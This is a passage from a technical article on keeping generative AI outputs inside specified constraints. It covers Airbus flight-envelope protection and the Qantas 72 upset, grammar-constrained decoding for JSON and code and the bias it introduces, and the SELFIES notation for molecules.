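# Keeping Generative AI Systems Inside Human-Specified Envelopes

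## What an envelope is and what its guarantee depends on

A generative AI system produces something new each time it runs, such as a paragraph, a molecule, a drug dose or a payment request. An envelope is a set of permitted outputs, actions or states that people specify in advance and software enforces, whatever the model proposes. The specification is the formal text that defines the set, such as a grammar, a formula or an inequality. If the enforcement works, the system stays inside the envelope regardless of how the model arrived at its proposal.

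The term "envelope" comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which pilots can control it and its structure will hold. When Airbus introduced the A320 in 1988, it built protection of that envelope into the flight controls. The A320 is fly-by-wire, which means the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, and the computers move the control surfaces.

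Airbus (2023) says that in "normal law", the usual control mode, its aircraft limit speed, pitch, bank, the load on the structure and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air, which causes a stall if it grows too large). They also add engine thrust when the aircraft is running short of energy. These limits are firm, and Code7700, a website for pilots that draws on the Airbus training manual, explains that a pilot who needs an extreme manoeuvre can push the stick as far as it goes, at any speed. Airbus says loss-of-control accidents fell by 89% for the latest generations of aircraft with such protection. That is the manufacturer's own figure, and newer aircraft differ from older ones in many other ways, but there is little doubt that the protection helps.

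### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the protection itself caused injuries when Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, abruptly pitched nose down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The fullest account is *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB).

The A330 has three angle-of-attack sensors, each feeding its own data unit. The flight control computers compared the three readings twenty-five times a second and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers instead used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a reading stayed wrong for more than a second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. This worked well against a sensor that jumped, drifted or produced a single false spike.

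The computers were vulnerable at the end of the 1.2 seconds, when they averaged one sample from each of the first two sensors without checking either against the median. On flight 72, the first data unit had begun sending false spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second period and ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another occurred as the period ended. The true angle was about 2.3° and the spike was 50.6°, so their average was 26°, far above the 1° to 10° at which an A330 normally flies.

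Two mechanisms that respond to a high angle of attack contributed 4° and 6° of nose-down elevator. The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft lost 690 feet before it climbed back. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, and many of the injured had been sitting with their seat belts undone. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. A larger error might have done less harm, because if the false average had exceeded 30°, the computers would have left normal law and the 4° mechanism would have switched off.

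The system was not badly built. The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340, a rate within the certification limits for an accident of this severity. The engineers' safety assessment had listed a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract, and it identified one way this could happen, which was two data units going wrong together, with a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. They had concluded that no fault in a single unit could cause it. The flaw came in with the 1.2-second memory, which was part of the fix for a different problem with the sensor logic that a test flight had exposed in December 1991.

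The crew could have prevented the dive only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit, but their displays showed no instruction to do so. When the same fault occurred on another of the airline's A330s that December, the crew followed a new Airbus procedure and switched that part off within 28 seconds. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

### Tokens, states and policies

The later cases replace the pilot with a generative model, so it helps to know what such a model does. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

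p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A separate piece of software, the sampler, draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position, and the process repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end. The finished answer doesn't go through an approval step unless someone builds one.

The formula has a consequence that matters here. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, however small. Training and instructions can make a forbidden token very unlikely. To make it impossible, something outside the formula has to remove it. (Many samplers discard the least likely tokens anyway, but a cut by likelihood is not a cut by rule.)

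For systems that act in the world, the standard description is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the action leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the route by which the system got there. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. (This is a technical use of the word. A company's refund policy is a rule, and in the vocabulary used here it belongs in the specification.) Training looks for a policy that maximises expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below one:

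E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Writing text fits this description well. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. Driving and insulin dosing fit less well because the transition rule depends on the road or the patient, and nobody knows it exactly. Designers instead predict consequences with a world model, a description of how actions change the environment.

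### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint applies to every single output or action. If E(s) is the set of actions permitted in state s, the requirement is that a_t lies in E(s_t) at every step t, and the software is built so that a violation cannot get out. A soft constraint makes violations less likely and leaves them possible. It may be a penalty during training, an instruction in the prompt, or a limit on an average. The last of these has a standard form, in which each action carries a cost c and the expected total must stay under a budget d:

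E[ Σ_t γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

Even a low violation rate per action can make a violation likely over many actions. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule on each action, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A system can also stay within a limit on average and still violate it badly. An airliner whose average bank angle was within its limit could still spend a minute upside down.

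### What a checker can and cannot enforce

Some sensible rules cannot become hard constraints. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers an assistant that sends email and transfers money for its user. Each action the assistant proposes goes through a gate, a component that allows, blocks or replaces the action before it takes effect. One possible rule is that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes access. A violation occurs at a definite moment, when a message goes out after the revocation, and nothing that happens later can undo it. Rules of this kind are called safety properties, meaning that every sequence of events that breaks the rule has a finite opening part that is enough to establish the violation. A gate can enforce this rule by remembering only whether the user has revoked access, and refusing to send if so.

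The rule that every payment is eventually confirmed is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. However long a payment has gone unconfirmed, the confirmation may still arrive. If a gate lets the payment through, it cannot take the money back, and if it blocks the payment, it may block one that was about to be confirmed. A mechanism that could hold the payment until the confirmation came could enforce the rule, but a gate has to decide immediately, and Ray proves that safety properties are the only rules such a gate can enforce exactly. A deadline such as "confirmed within a day" would make the rule a safety property, since the violation appears when the day ends. But a gate cannot stop the day from ending, and blocking the assistant will not make anyone confirm the payment.

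"Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that forbids the letter e counts as a safety property, while a harmless rule may not.

A gate is sound if, given its assumptions, it never lets a violation through. It is transparent if it never changes behaviour that was already compliant. Achieving both is difficult, although a gate can be sound simply by blocking everything, or transparent simply by allowing everything.

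Flight 72 shows why transparency is more than a convenience. The protection did not let the aircraft stall, but it overrode level flight at 2.3°, which was compliant by any standard. In Ray's model, blocking is always a safe default because a blocked action has no effect on the outside world. This is true of an unsent email but not of an aircraft in flight, because leaving the elevators where they are also affects its path.

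### Four places to put a constraint

Designers can impose a constraint at four points between the model and the world.

The earliest is how outputs are represented. If a program needs one of five answers, its designer can have the model return a number from one to five instead of a sentence, which leaves no way to express a sixth answer.

A mask constrains the sampler by setting the probability of forbidden tokens or actions to zero before one is chosen, then rescaling the rest. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "perhaps" 0.3 and "no" 0.2, and the specification permits only yes or no. Masking makes "perhaps" impossible and raises "yes" to about 0.71 and "no" to about 0.29, which keeps the ratio between them the same.

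Training, by contrast, changes the model itself. Developers penalise violations, or train under a cost budget like the one above, until the model commits fewer of them. No extra component has to run when the model is in use. The constraint is soft, because the trained model still assigns some probability to every possible output.

The last point is a gate between a proposed action and its effect, where the Airbus computers sit. A gate can check the whole action, including details such as the recipient and the amount, and it can work even when the designer has no access to the model's internals.

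A mask or gate that checks only the present step can act too late. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but every available action ends in a collision. A shield is a mask or gate computed from a model of the environment, so that it also rules out actions that lead to violations later. Airbus's angle-of-attack protection is somewhat similar, since it acts before the stall.

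### Four assumptions behind any guarantee

A guarantee about an envelope is a conditional statement, and four conditions recur in every case that follows.

The specification has to match what people meant. The difference between the two is the specification gap. Airbus describes its load protection as keeping vertical acceleration within limits that are safe for the airframe. On flight 72, the recorders registered a peak of −0.80 g (the reading on the ground is 1 g). Inspectors found no damage outside the cabin, but passengers inside had hit the ceiling. A limit written to protect an aircraft's structure does not necessarily protect people who aren't wearing seat belts.

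An envelope's guarantee holds only if its inputs are true. The flight control computers on flight 72 responded correctly to an angle reading of 26°, but the reading was wrong. Redundant sensors reduce this risk without removing it. Flight 72 had three sensors, and two of them were right throughout. Bad data can also come from sources other than sensors. In October 2025 a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise without any command from its pilots, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Airbus then warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data, as Kammel and Philip (2025) reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*. With language models, the gate often depends on facts that no sensor can measure, such as whether an email contains personal information. It then has to rely on a judge, a fallible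 learned classifier that estimates whether an action breaks a rule.

The model of the environment has to be right and stay right. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or tested for and those in which it is used. Airbus knew in 1991 that false angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had only a very few. But the data unit was a new type, so the earlier experience was a limited guide, and in 2008 one such unit produced many spikes.

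The AI system itself can also change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with the aircraft and reactors for which engineers first wrote safety cases, the documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Those arguments rely on precise specifications and on components that respond to the same input in the same way. An application built on another company's language model can change overnight because the provider has updated the model. A mask that checks every token against a fixed grammar keeps its guarantee through such an update, but an average measured on the old model does not carry over to the new one. A judge's error rate does not carry over either if the new model phrases things differently.

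Finally, the guarantee requires every effect to pass through the check. Even the Airbus protections have a gap. Code7700 notes that the freedom to use full stick in normal law does not extend to the rudder, which pilots do not normally use in symmetrical flight. Such gaps are easier to miss with software agents. A check on an assistant's email tool guarantees nothing about email if the assistant can also run programs, because it can send a message with a few lines of code.

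## Language-model answers forced into a JSON schema or grammar

A program that calls a language model usually needs the answer in a form that other software can read, most commonly JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format for labelled data. For example, a shop that sorts customer messages by urgency might want either {"urgent": true} or {"urgent": false}. If the model writes "Yes, this looks urgent" instead, or leaves out the closing brace, the shop's software stops with an error.

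Instructions in the prompt make formatting errors rarer. Grammar-constrained decoding rules them out by masking tokens that don't fit the format, so the sampler can't draw them. This is among the most favourable cases for a hard constraint, because the rule concerns only the text and the decoder produces all of it. The guarantee therefore needs no sensors or world model.

### From grammar to mask

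A grammar is a set of rules for building strings, and its language is the set of all strings that the rules can build. The shop's answer needs two rules:

```
answer → { "urgent" : value }
value  → true | false
```

JSON Schema is another notation for the same purpose. A schema lists the fields an object must have, the type of each value and any further limits. The engine, the software that computes the masks, translates the schema into a grammar or an equivalent form.

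As the model generates text, a parser reads it from left to right and records its position in the grammar, called the parser state. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so the state has to include a stack of the brackets still open. A parser with such a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and the grammars it can follow are called context-free.

For each new token, the model first computes its probabilities p as usual. The engine then uses the parser state to find the set A of valid next tokens, meaning those after which the text can still grow into a complete string of the language. The mask removes every other token and rescales the rest by their sum α:

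q(i) = p(i) / α if i is in A, and 0 otherwise, where α = Σ_{i in A} p(i)

The sampler draws a token from q, the parser advances past it, and the cycle repeats. The probability that the model itself gave to valid tokens is α, which *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the feasible mass.

Suppose the text so far is `{"urgent":` and the model gives "true" a probability of 0.5, "yes" 0.3, "false" 0.1 and all other tokens a combined 0.1. Only "true" and "false" fit the grammar, so the feasible mass, their total probability, is 0.6. After either one, the closing brace is the only valid token, so the sampler draws it no matter how little probability the model gave it.

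### Tokens that straddle grammar symbols

A model's tokens seldom line up with the symbols of a grammar, because the tokens come from statistics on large amounts of text and the symbols come from whoever wrote the grammar. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) shows a game script in which one token consists of an opening parenthesis, which ends one element of the grammar, and an opening brace, which begins the next.

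A symbol can also span several tokens. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses formulas containing the operator bvand, which a model may write as "b", then "v", then the rest. After "b" and "v", no symbol is complete, so the parser's state has not changed, even though only three operators in the grammar are still possible.

Engines therefore use a lexer to track the characters inside the unfinished symbol and a parser to track the sequence of finished symbols. A token is valid if the lexer and parser can still reach a complete text after processing its characters.

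Testing the whole vocabulary like this at every step would be slow, so engines such as SynCode and XGrammar do much of the checking before the model starts, by working out which tokens fit where. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, by Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, presented an engine that did this preparation 17.71 times faster than existing ones. Those engines needed tens of minutes at the time to prepare a common grammar.

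Li and colleagues can't prepare much in advance because their rules change as the program grows. Their engine draws a token, tests it, and draws another only if the test fails. Current models mostly generate valid code, so the first draw usually passes, and the method ran more than three times as fast as compiling full masks. They handle tokens that straddle two symbols with token healing. The engine takes the straddling token back, keeps the characters that completed the old symbol, and requires the next token to begin with those characters. The model can then choose the same token again under the rule for the next symbol.

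### What the guarantee covers

Every finished output conforms to the schema or grammar. The empty text can grow into a valid string, each permitted token preserves that possibility, and the engine permits the end marker only when the string is complete. This guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the model.

Most of the trouble with schema-constrained answers comes from responses that don't finish. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, which announced the feature to developers in August 2024, promised valid JSON only if the model did not refuse the request and nothing cut the response off.

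A mask guarantees that the text can still become valid, which is a safety property in the sense of the previous section, but not that it will become valid, which is not a safety property. JSON allows any amount of white space between symbols, so a model can print blank lines until it reaches its token limit without breaking the grammar. It can also keep adding digits to a number or repeating the last item in a list. In each case, the text remains a valid beginning of a JSON document, but the shop's software receives an incomplete one.

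In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested open-weight models (which anyone can download) on reasoning problems in four formats. Masking raised the share of well-formed answers from 55.7% to 92.2%. With masking, the share was 96.2% for JSON but only 81.4% for the typesetting language LaTeX. The remaining failures were most likely unfinished outputs, since a working mask prevents most other formatting errors.

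A token limit sets a deadline for the rule that the output will eventually become valid. The payment gate in the previous section could not enforce a deadline because the confirmation had to come from someone else. A decoder writes the closing brackets itself, so it can force them in time if it knows how many tokens they will take.

Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, compute this distance to completion. Before decoding starts, they calculate how many tokens are needed to get from each parser state to the end of a valid string, for stacks up to a fixed height. During decoding, they discard any token that would make the distance exceed the remaining budget, and they favour tokens that shorten it. They prove that every output is valid and that, if the computed distance from the start fits the budget, the decoder returns at least one complete output. According to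 their comparison, Outlines, SynCode and XGrammar check whether a text can still become valid but ignore how many tokens are left. In experiments on JSON, database queries and temporal-logic formulas, they report consistently valid outputs and better completions than existing methods.

A forced ending guarantees only the form of the output. If a list should have sixty entries and the budget runs out near the fortieth, the decoder will produce a well-formed list of about forty entries.

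Engines also differ in how much of a schema they enforce. According to *Structured outputs*, the documentation for Databricks' model-serving product, the service limits a schema to 64 keys and doesn't enforce keywords such as maxLength, which caps the length of a text. If a developer sets maxLength and relies on the mask alone, an answer can exceed the cap without any warning. Running an ordinary validator on the finished answer is an easy way to catch this.

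### How masking changes which answer comes out

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a mask does not preserve the ratio between the probabilities of two permitted answers, even though it preserves the ratio between those of two permitted tokens.

The usual measure of how far one distribution has moved from another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between them:

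KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q(i) log( q(i) / p(i) )

For every permitted token the ratio q(i)/p(i) is 1/α, so a masked step costs exactly log(1/α). With natural logarithms, a feasible mass of 0.6 costs 0.51 and a feasible mass of 0.01 costs 4.6. Over a whole answer y of T tokens, the divisions multiply and the costs add up:

q(y) = p(y) / (α_1 α_2 … α_T)

KL = E_q[ Σ_t log(1/α_t) ]

Reddy and colleagues call this total the projection tax. The formula for q(y) also shows where the bias comes from. Masking boosts each answer by a factor of 1/(α_1 … α_T), which is largest for answers that pass through steps with low feasible mass. At those steps, the model gave nearly all its probability to tokens the grammar forbids, so masking gives the largest boosts to the answers the model was least likely to finish.

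For example, a model might give the first token A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, where the grammar allows both. The probability that the model then completes a valid string is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. (A might be a token that nearly always opens a chatty sentence.) Without a mask, the model produces a valid string starting with A with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and one starting with B with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the total probability of a valid string is 0.099.

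| | Model without a mask | Model with a mask | Model's own distribution over valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, starts with A | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Valid, starts with B | 0.090 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Invalid | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

Masking picks A 90% of the time, whereas the model's own distribution over valid strings picks it about 9% of the time. The first step adds no KL divergence from the model's original distribution, because both tokens are valid and the feasible mass is 1. The ending adds log(1/0.01) = 4.61 after A and log(1/0.9) = 0.11 after B, or 4.16 on average. Any sampler that never produces an invalid string has a divergence of at least log(1/0.099) = 2.31. The other 1.8 or so is the distortion caused by masking.

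Özgü and colleagues give a starker example, adapted from Park and colleagues. The valid strings are 00000 and all sixteen five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1. A model that chooses each digit by a fair coin toss should produce each valid string with probability 1/17. Under a mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because the first digit is 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

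With a real model, the gap between masked decoding and the model's own distribution over valid strings varies widely. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured it for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outputs and equals 1 when they don't overlap. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON languages of 3 to 24 strings. It reached 0.996 on strings of balanced brackets, where the model without a mask would have produced a valid string about once in ten million attempts.

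*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking can't reduce accuracy when the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning stay the same and the right answer satisfies the constraint. The proof is correct and, despite the apparent conflict with the analysis above, follows from the same formula. No α exceeds 1, so q(y) is at least p(y) for every valid answer. In the example, the probability of valid strings starting with B rises from 0.09 to 0.10.

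The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the unmasked accuracy counts every malformed output as a failure. Suppose the right answers are the ones starting with B. A program that discards malformed outputs and retries needs about ten attempts on average and ends up with a right answer 91% of the time, whereas the masked decoder needs one attempt and is right 10% of the time. Software can detect a malformed answer by checking its format and then retry, but that check can't detect a well-formed wrong answer.

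Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, up to 17.4%, from constraints that encode something about the answer as well as its format. They permitted only strings of exactly four letters for a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, and only non-negative integers for school arithmetic problems. Such constraints help as long as the right answer satisfies them, but if the answer to an arithmetic problem is −3, the mask prevents the model from giving it.

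### Correcting the bias

Rejection sampling, which repeats the request until the output is valid, exactly reproduces the model's own distribution over valid strings. But it is impractical when valid strings are rare, as with the balanced brackets.

The exact correction within a single pass is simple to state. The decoder should weight each valid token i by the probability Φ(i) that the model, continuing freely from there, would end up with a valid string:

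correct share of i = p(i) Φ(i) / Σ_{j in A} p(j) Φ(j)

In the example, Φ is 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B, which gives shares of 9% and 91%. Park and colleagues call Φ the expected future grammaticality, and they call sampling with these shares grammar-aligned decoding. Nie and colleagues prove that plain masking gives the right shares only if Φ is the same for every valid token. They also prove that computing Φ exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a difficult puzzle, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

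Park and colleagues therefore proposed to learn Φ from samples. Their algorithm, ASAp, starts as plain masking. Whenever a sample shows that some beginning leads to invalid text, ASAp subtracts the corresponding probability from its estimate, and with enough samples it converges on the right distribution. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that ASAp can take thousands of samples even to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that its speed falls towards that of rejection sampling when text can be invalid in many different ways, since it has to discover each of them.

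Looking one token ahead requires less computation. Nie and colleagues found that it cut the distance by 14% on balanced brackets with almost no slowdown, but it gave worse results on some JSON schemas. Exact calculation cut the distance by 97%, but it is feasible only for small or simple languages.

The most practical correction so far is SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues. They noticed that the engine's parser and lexer states already contain much information about Φ. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 answers without a mask and record which ones are valid. They then fit a small statistical model that predicts validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During decoding, they multiply each masked probability by this prediction. Because the mask stays in place, the output is still guaranteed to follow the grammar.

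They tested it on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, using Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. A version based on logistic regression, a simple prediction method, came closer to the model's own distribution than plain masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and reduced the average KL divergence by a factor of four to five. It took 2.52 seconds per answer, compared with 2.97 for masking, probably because it avoids some of the long detours that masking forces on the model. ASAp took 16.62 seconds and, with a cap of 100 samples, was further from the model's distribution than plain masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. Results on four database queries were mixed, and masking remained best on the one query that had to join two tables.

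These results measure faithfulness to the model and don't establish that the answers were better. If the model is wrong about a question, a faithful sample will be wrong too, and for most users the model's errors are a larger problem than unfaithful sampling.

### Letting the model write freely first

Another way to reduce the harm from masking is to change p without changing the mask. The feasible mass depends on the preceding text. If a worked solution comes before the JSON, the model gives a high probability to the opening brace and to the right value, so the mask removes little.

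Reddy and colleagues presented their version, draft-conditioned constrained decoding, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. A model first writes a draft with no constraint. Then the same model, or a smaller one, reads the question and the draft and writes the JSON under the mask. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model and from 86.4% to 95.2% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Averaged over six models and four problem sets, it rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

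The paper attributes the improvement to higher feasible mass, but its own example suggests a simpler reason, which is that the mask in ordinary constrained decoding left the model no room to write down its working. The problem is to find x if 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the schema has a single field for the final answer. The draft method returned 14, which is correct. Ordinary constrained decoding returned 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, so the model gave the result of the first step as its answer.

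Whether the schema leaves room for reasoning probably also explains a sharp disagreement about what causes the loss of accuracy. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Reddy and colleagues found that describing the format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points, and that switching on the mask lowered it by roughly another 10 to 30. In tests by Lee and colleagues, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and the mask lowered it by only a further 1.6. But the schemas of Lee and colleagues contain a field for reasoning before the field for the answer, so their masked models could still reason before answering. The masked models of Reddy and colleagues could not do so if the schema in their example is typical of their experiments.

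A comparison of eleven open-weight models by Nguyen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They held the prompt and expected format fixed, and every set-up left room for reasoning. Masking for both format and validity consistently did better than free decoding, though often by only two or three points. On balance, the mask itself seems to reduce accuracy little on such tasks, while a schema without room for reasoning can reduce it a lot. A reasoning field can help only if it comes before the answer, because a model writes from left to right.

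Separating reasoning from formatting works in several forms. Lee and colleagues let models answer in plain prose and then convert the answer in a second call, which significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before its visible answer improved results in 43 and worsened them in 11. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) separates the two steps in a single pass. The model reasons freely until it produces a trigger token, which switches on the mask. All the answers were in the right format, and the method added 5 to 20 tokens.

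The sizes of these losses will soon be out of date. Three of the four commercial models that Lee and colleagues tested lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and all of them are older and smaller than the best models of late 2026. Enforcing the format with a mask could still cause unexpected losses, though. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, did well with masked JSON but lost 59 points on mathematics when the mask enforced XML, another format for labelled data. Instead of a solution, it wrote in the correct field, in valid XML, that one should proceed to solve the problem by algebra. Its predecessor did not have this problem with the same prompt, so a team that upgraded would still have been guaranteed valid XML but would have lost most of its correct answers.

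### Training a model for its grammar

Drafts and corrections take effect each time the model runs, whereas *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains the model in advance so that its most likely outputs already follow the grammar. This training is a soft constraint, and the mask still applies as a hard constraint.

For each training input, the model writes four candidate outputs under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model, running without the mask, then scores each candidate by the probability of the output given the input and the probability of the input given the output. The second score is low for bland outputs that could have come from almost any input. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the candidates that score higher than the others in their group, without anyone having to supply correct answers.

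They applied this to translating English into glosses (a written notation for sign language), classifying scientific abstracts, and finding names in text, using models of one, three and eight billion parameters. Scores were on average 9.8 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than with greedy masked decoding, which always takes the most likely valid token. The smallest model's translation score rose from 34.2 to 57.0. Each answer takes no more computation than before.

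The method doesn't always score higher. On finding names, the untrained eight-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, while the trained model scored 78.7 with greedy decoding. The model also has to be retrained whenever the grammar changes, so the method is a poor fit for a service whose customers each bring their own schema, but a reasonable one for a company that uses the same format millions of times.

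### From syntax to types and scope

A mask can help far more when the format is most of the task. In one of Reddy and colleagues' test sets, models translate English into first-order logic, and a theorem prover checks the result. Models given only instructions and examples scored between 0% and 1%. With a grammar mask they scored between 15% and 23%, and with a draft as well between 18% and 32%, so most of the formulas were still wrong. A single misplaced symbol ruins a formula, which is why removing such errors made a large difference.

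Program code has rules that a context-free grammar can't express. A grammar can require that an assignment consist of a name, an equals sign and an expression, but not that the program has declared the name, or that the expression is a number where the program needs one. Compilers normally check these things on a complete program, but a mask has to check them on an unfinished one.

Li and colleagues do this for sLua, their strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua. Their engine keeps a table of the variables in scope and their types. It splits the language's grammar into small grammars with empty slots, and fills the slots from the table as the program grows. Where the program needs text, for example, the grammar permits quoted text, a text variable in scope, or a call to a function that returns text. If several constructions could follow, the engine keeps a separate parser for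 each one and drops any that don't match the next characters.

By construction, a finished sLua program can't use an undeclared variable or put a number where text belongs, so those compile errors don't occur. Around the same time, Mündler and colleagues developed a similar method for the widely used language TypeScript. Its aim, as Li and colleagues describe it, was the more modest one of reducing compile errors and making more programs work correctly.

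Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain restrictions, the scripts will run without errors and eventually stop. No method can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, so the proof relies on limiting what sLua scripts can do and carefully designing the functions they can call. They apply this to a video game in which a model invents new abilities for characters while people play. The restrictions are worthwhile there because no programmer is on hand to fix a crash, but in general software they would exclude much of what programmers need.

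### What validity leaves open

These guarantees cover the form of an output, not whether it is correct. {"answer": "27"} is valid JSON even when the right answer is a different number. {"urgent": false} is also a valid reply to a customer who reports a smell of gas from a new heater. A program can satisfy every rule on types and scope and still delete the wrong files. Machine-checked proofs can cover more of what a program does, but only what someone has written into a specification.

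Harmful content is no easier to exclude. A mask can ban particular words, and Nguyen and colleagues ran a preliminary trial of masks that filter prohibited content. But ordinary words can form a threat, and nobody has a grammar that generates all harmless sentences and no harmful ones.

A strict schema can remove a safeguard. If the only permitted outputs are filled-in forms, a model that would normally decline a request has no way to refuse. OpenAI dealt with this by adding a separate refusal message, which doesn't have to match the schema and which developers' software can detect. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its model can answer only true or false, so it has to return a verdict on every message, including blank ones and ones in a language it can't read. A third permitted value, such as "unclear", would let the model pass those messages to a person, but whoever writes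 the schema has to think of adding it.

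## Generated molecules and trajectories confined to an allowed region

Design-space bounding limits a generator to designs inside a region that someone fixed beforehand. A drug designer can use it to make every generated molecule obey the rules of chemical bonding, and a robot engineer can use it to make every generated movement smooth.

A mask can enforce a JSON schema one token at a time, but molecules and movements are harder to constrain. Two bonded atoms may be far apart in the text that describes the molecule, and a movement consists of continuous numbers, none of which is final until the model has finished. Designers can constrain molecules by using a notation that can describe only allowed ones, and can constrain movements and images by building the limits into the sampler.

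### A notation with no invalid strings

The standard way to write a molecule as text is SMILES (Simplified Molecular-Input Line-Entry System). Letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and a pair of matching numbers marks the two atoms that close a ring. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. For example, CCO is ethanol and C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbons.

A SMILES string can be invalid because a parenthesis or ring number is unmatched. It can also be well formed but describe an impossible molecule. In CO=C, the oxygen has a single bond to the first carbon and a double bond to the second, for a total of three, but a neutral oxygen atom forms only two.

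Krenn and colleagues (2020), in *Self-referencing embedded strings (SELFIES)*, introduced a notation that prevents both impossible bonds and unclosed branches or rings. The decoder reads the symbols from left to right and keeps count of the bonds the current atom has left. If a symbol specifies more bonds than are available, the decoder forms as many as it can. If none are left, it ignores the symbol. The SELFIES string [C][O][=C] specifies the same impossible double bond as CO=C, but the decoder makes it a single bond and returns dimethyl ether, a real molecule. Branches and rings need no closing mark because the decoder reads the symbol after a branch or ring symbol as a number giving the size of the branch or ring.

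The bond counts come from a table, which by default allows four bonds for carbon, three for nitrogen, two for oxygen and one for fluorine. *Recent advances in the self-referencing embedded strings (SELFIES) library* notes that the software enforces any table a user supplies, including one that makes no chemical sense.

The guarantee covers every string of SELFIES symbols, but a language model can still fail to produce such a string. *BioMatrix* (2026), which trained models on text, molecules and proteins together, measured 99.5% to 99.9% validity with SELFIES, compared with 95.1% to 99.4% with SMILES. It attributed the invalid SELFIES results to errors in the model's output rather than to the notation.

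### Models that could make mistakes learned more

*Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models* (Skinnider, 2024) argues that the long-standing view of invalid SMILES as a defect, and the extensive work to prevent them, were a mistake.

The experiment used 180 small language models, half trained on SMILES and half on SELFIES versions of the same molecules. The training sets held 30,000 to 300,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of molecules with known biological activity, or from GDB-13, a list of about 975 million possible drug-like molecules with up to 13 atoms other than hydrogen. Each model generated 500,000 strings. Skinnider discarded the invalid ones and compared the rest with the training set, mainly by the Fréchet ChemNet distance, which measures how much two sets of molecules differ in the internal features of a chemical neural network.

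The SELFIES models always produced valid molecules, while the SMILES models did so 90.2% of the time on average. But the SMILES models' molecules were significantly closer to the training data. This held for both databases, every training set size, and both transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and an older design. The advantage was larger for SMILES models that produced more invalid strings.

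Skinnider's explanation is that a model's invalid strings tend to be its worst guesses. They had lower probability than the valid ones, so throwing them away cleaned up the output. A SELFIES decoder keeps the bad guesses and repairs them. If D(s) is the molecule that the decoder builds from string s, p(s) is the model's probability of writing s, and v is the total probability of valid strings, the two policies give molecule m these probabilities:

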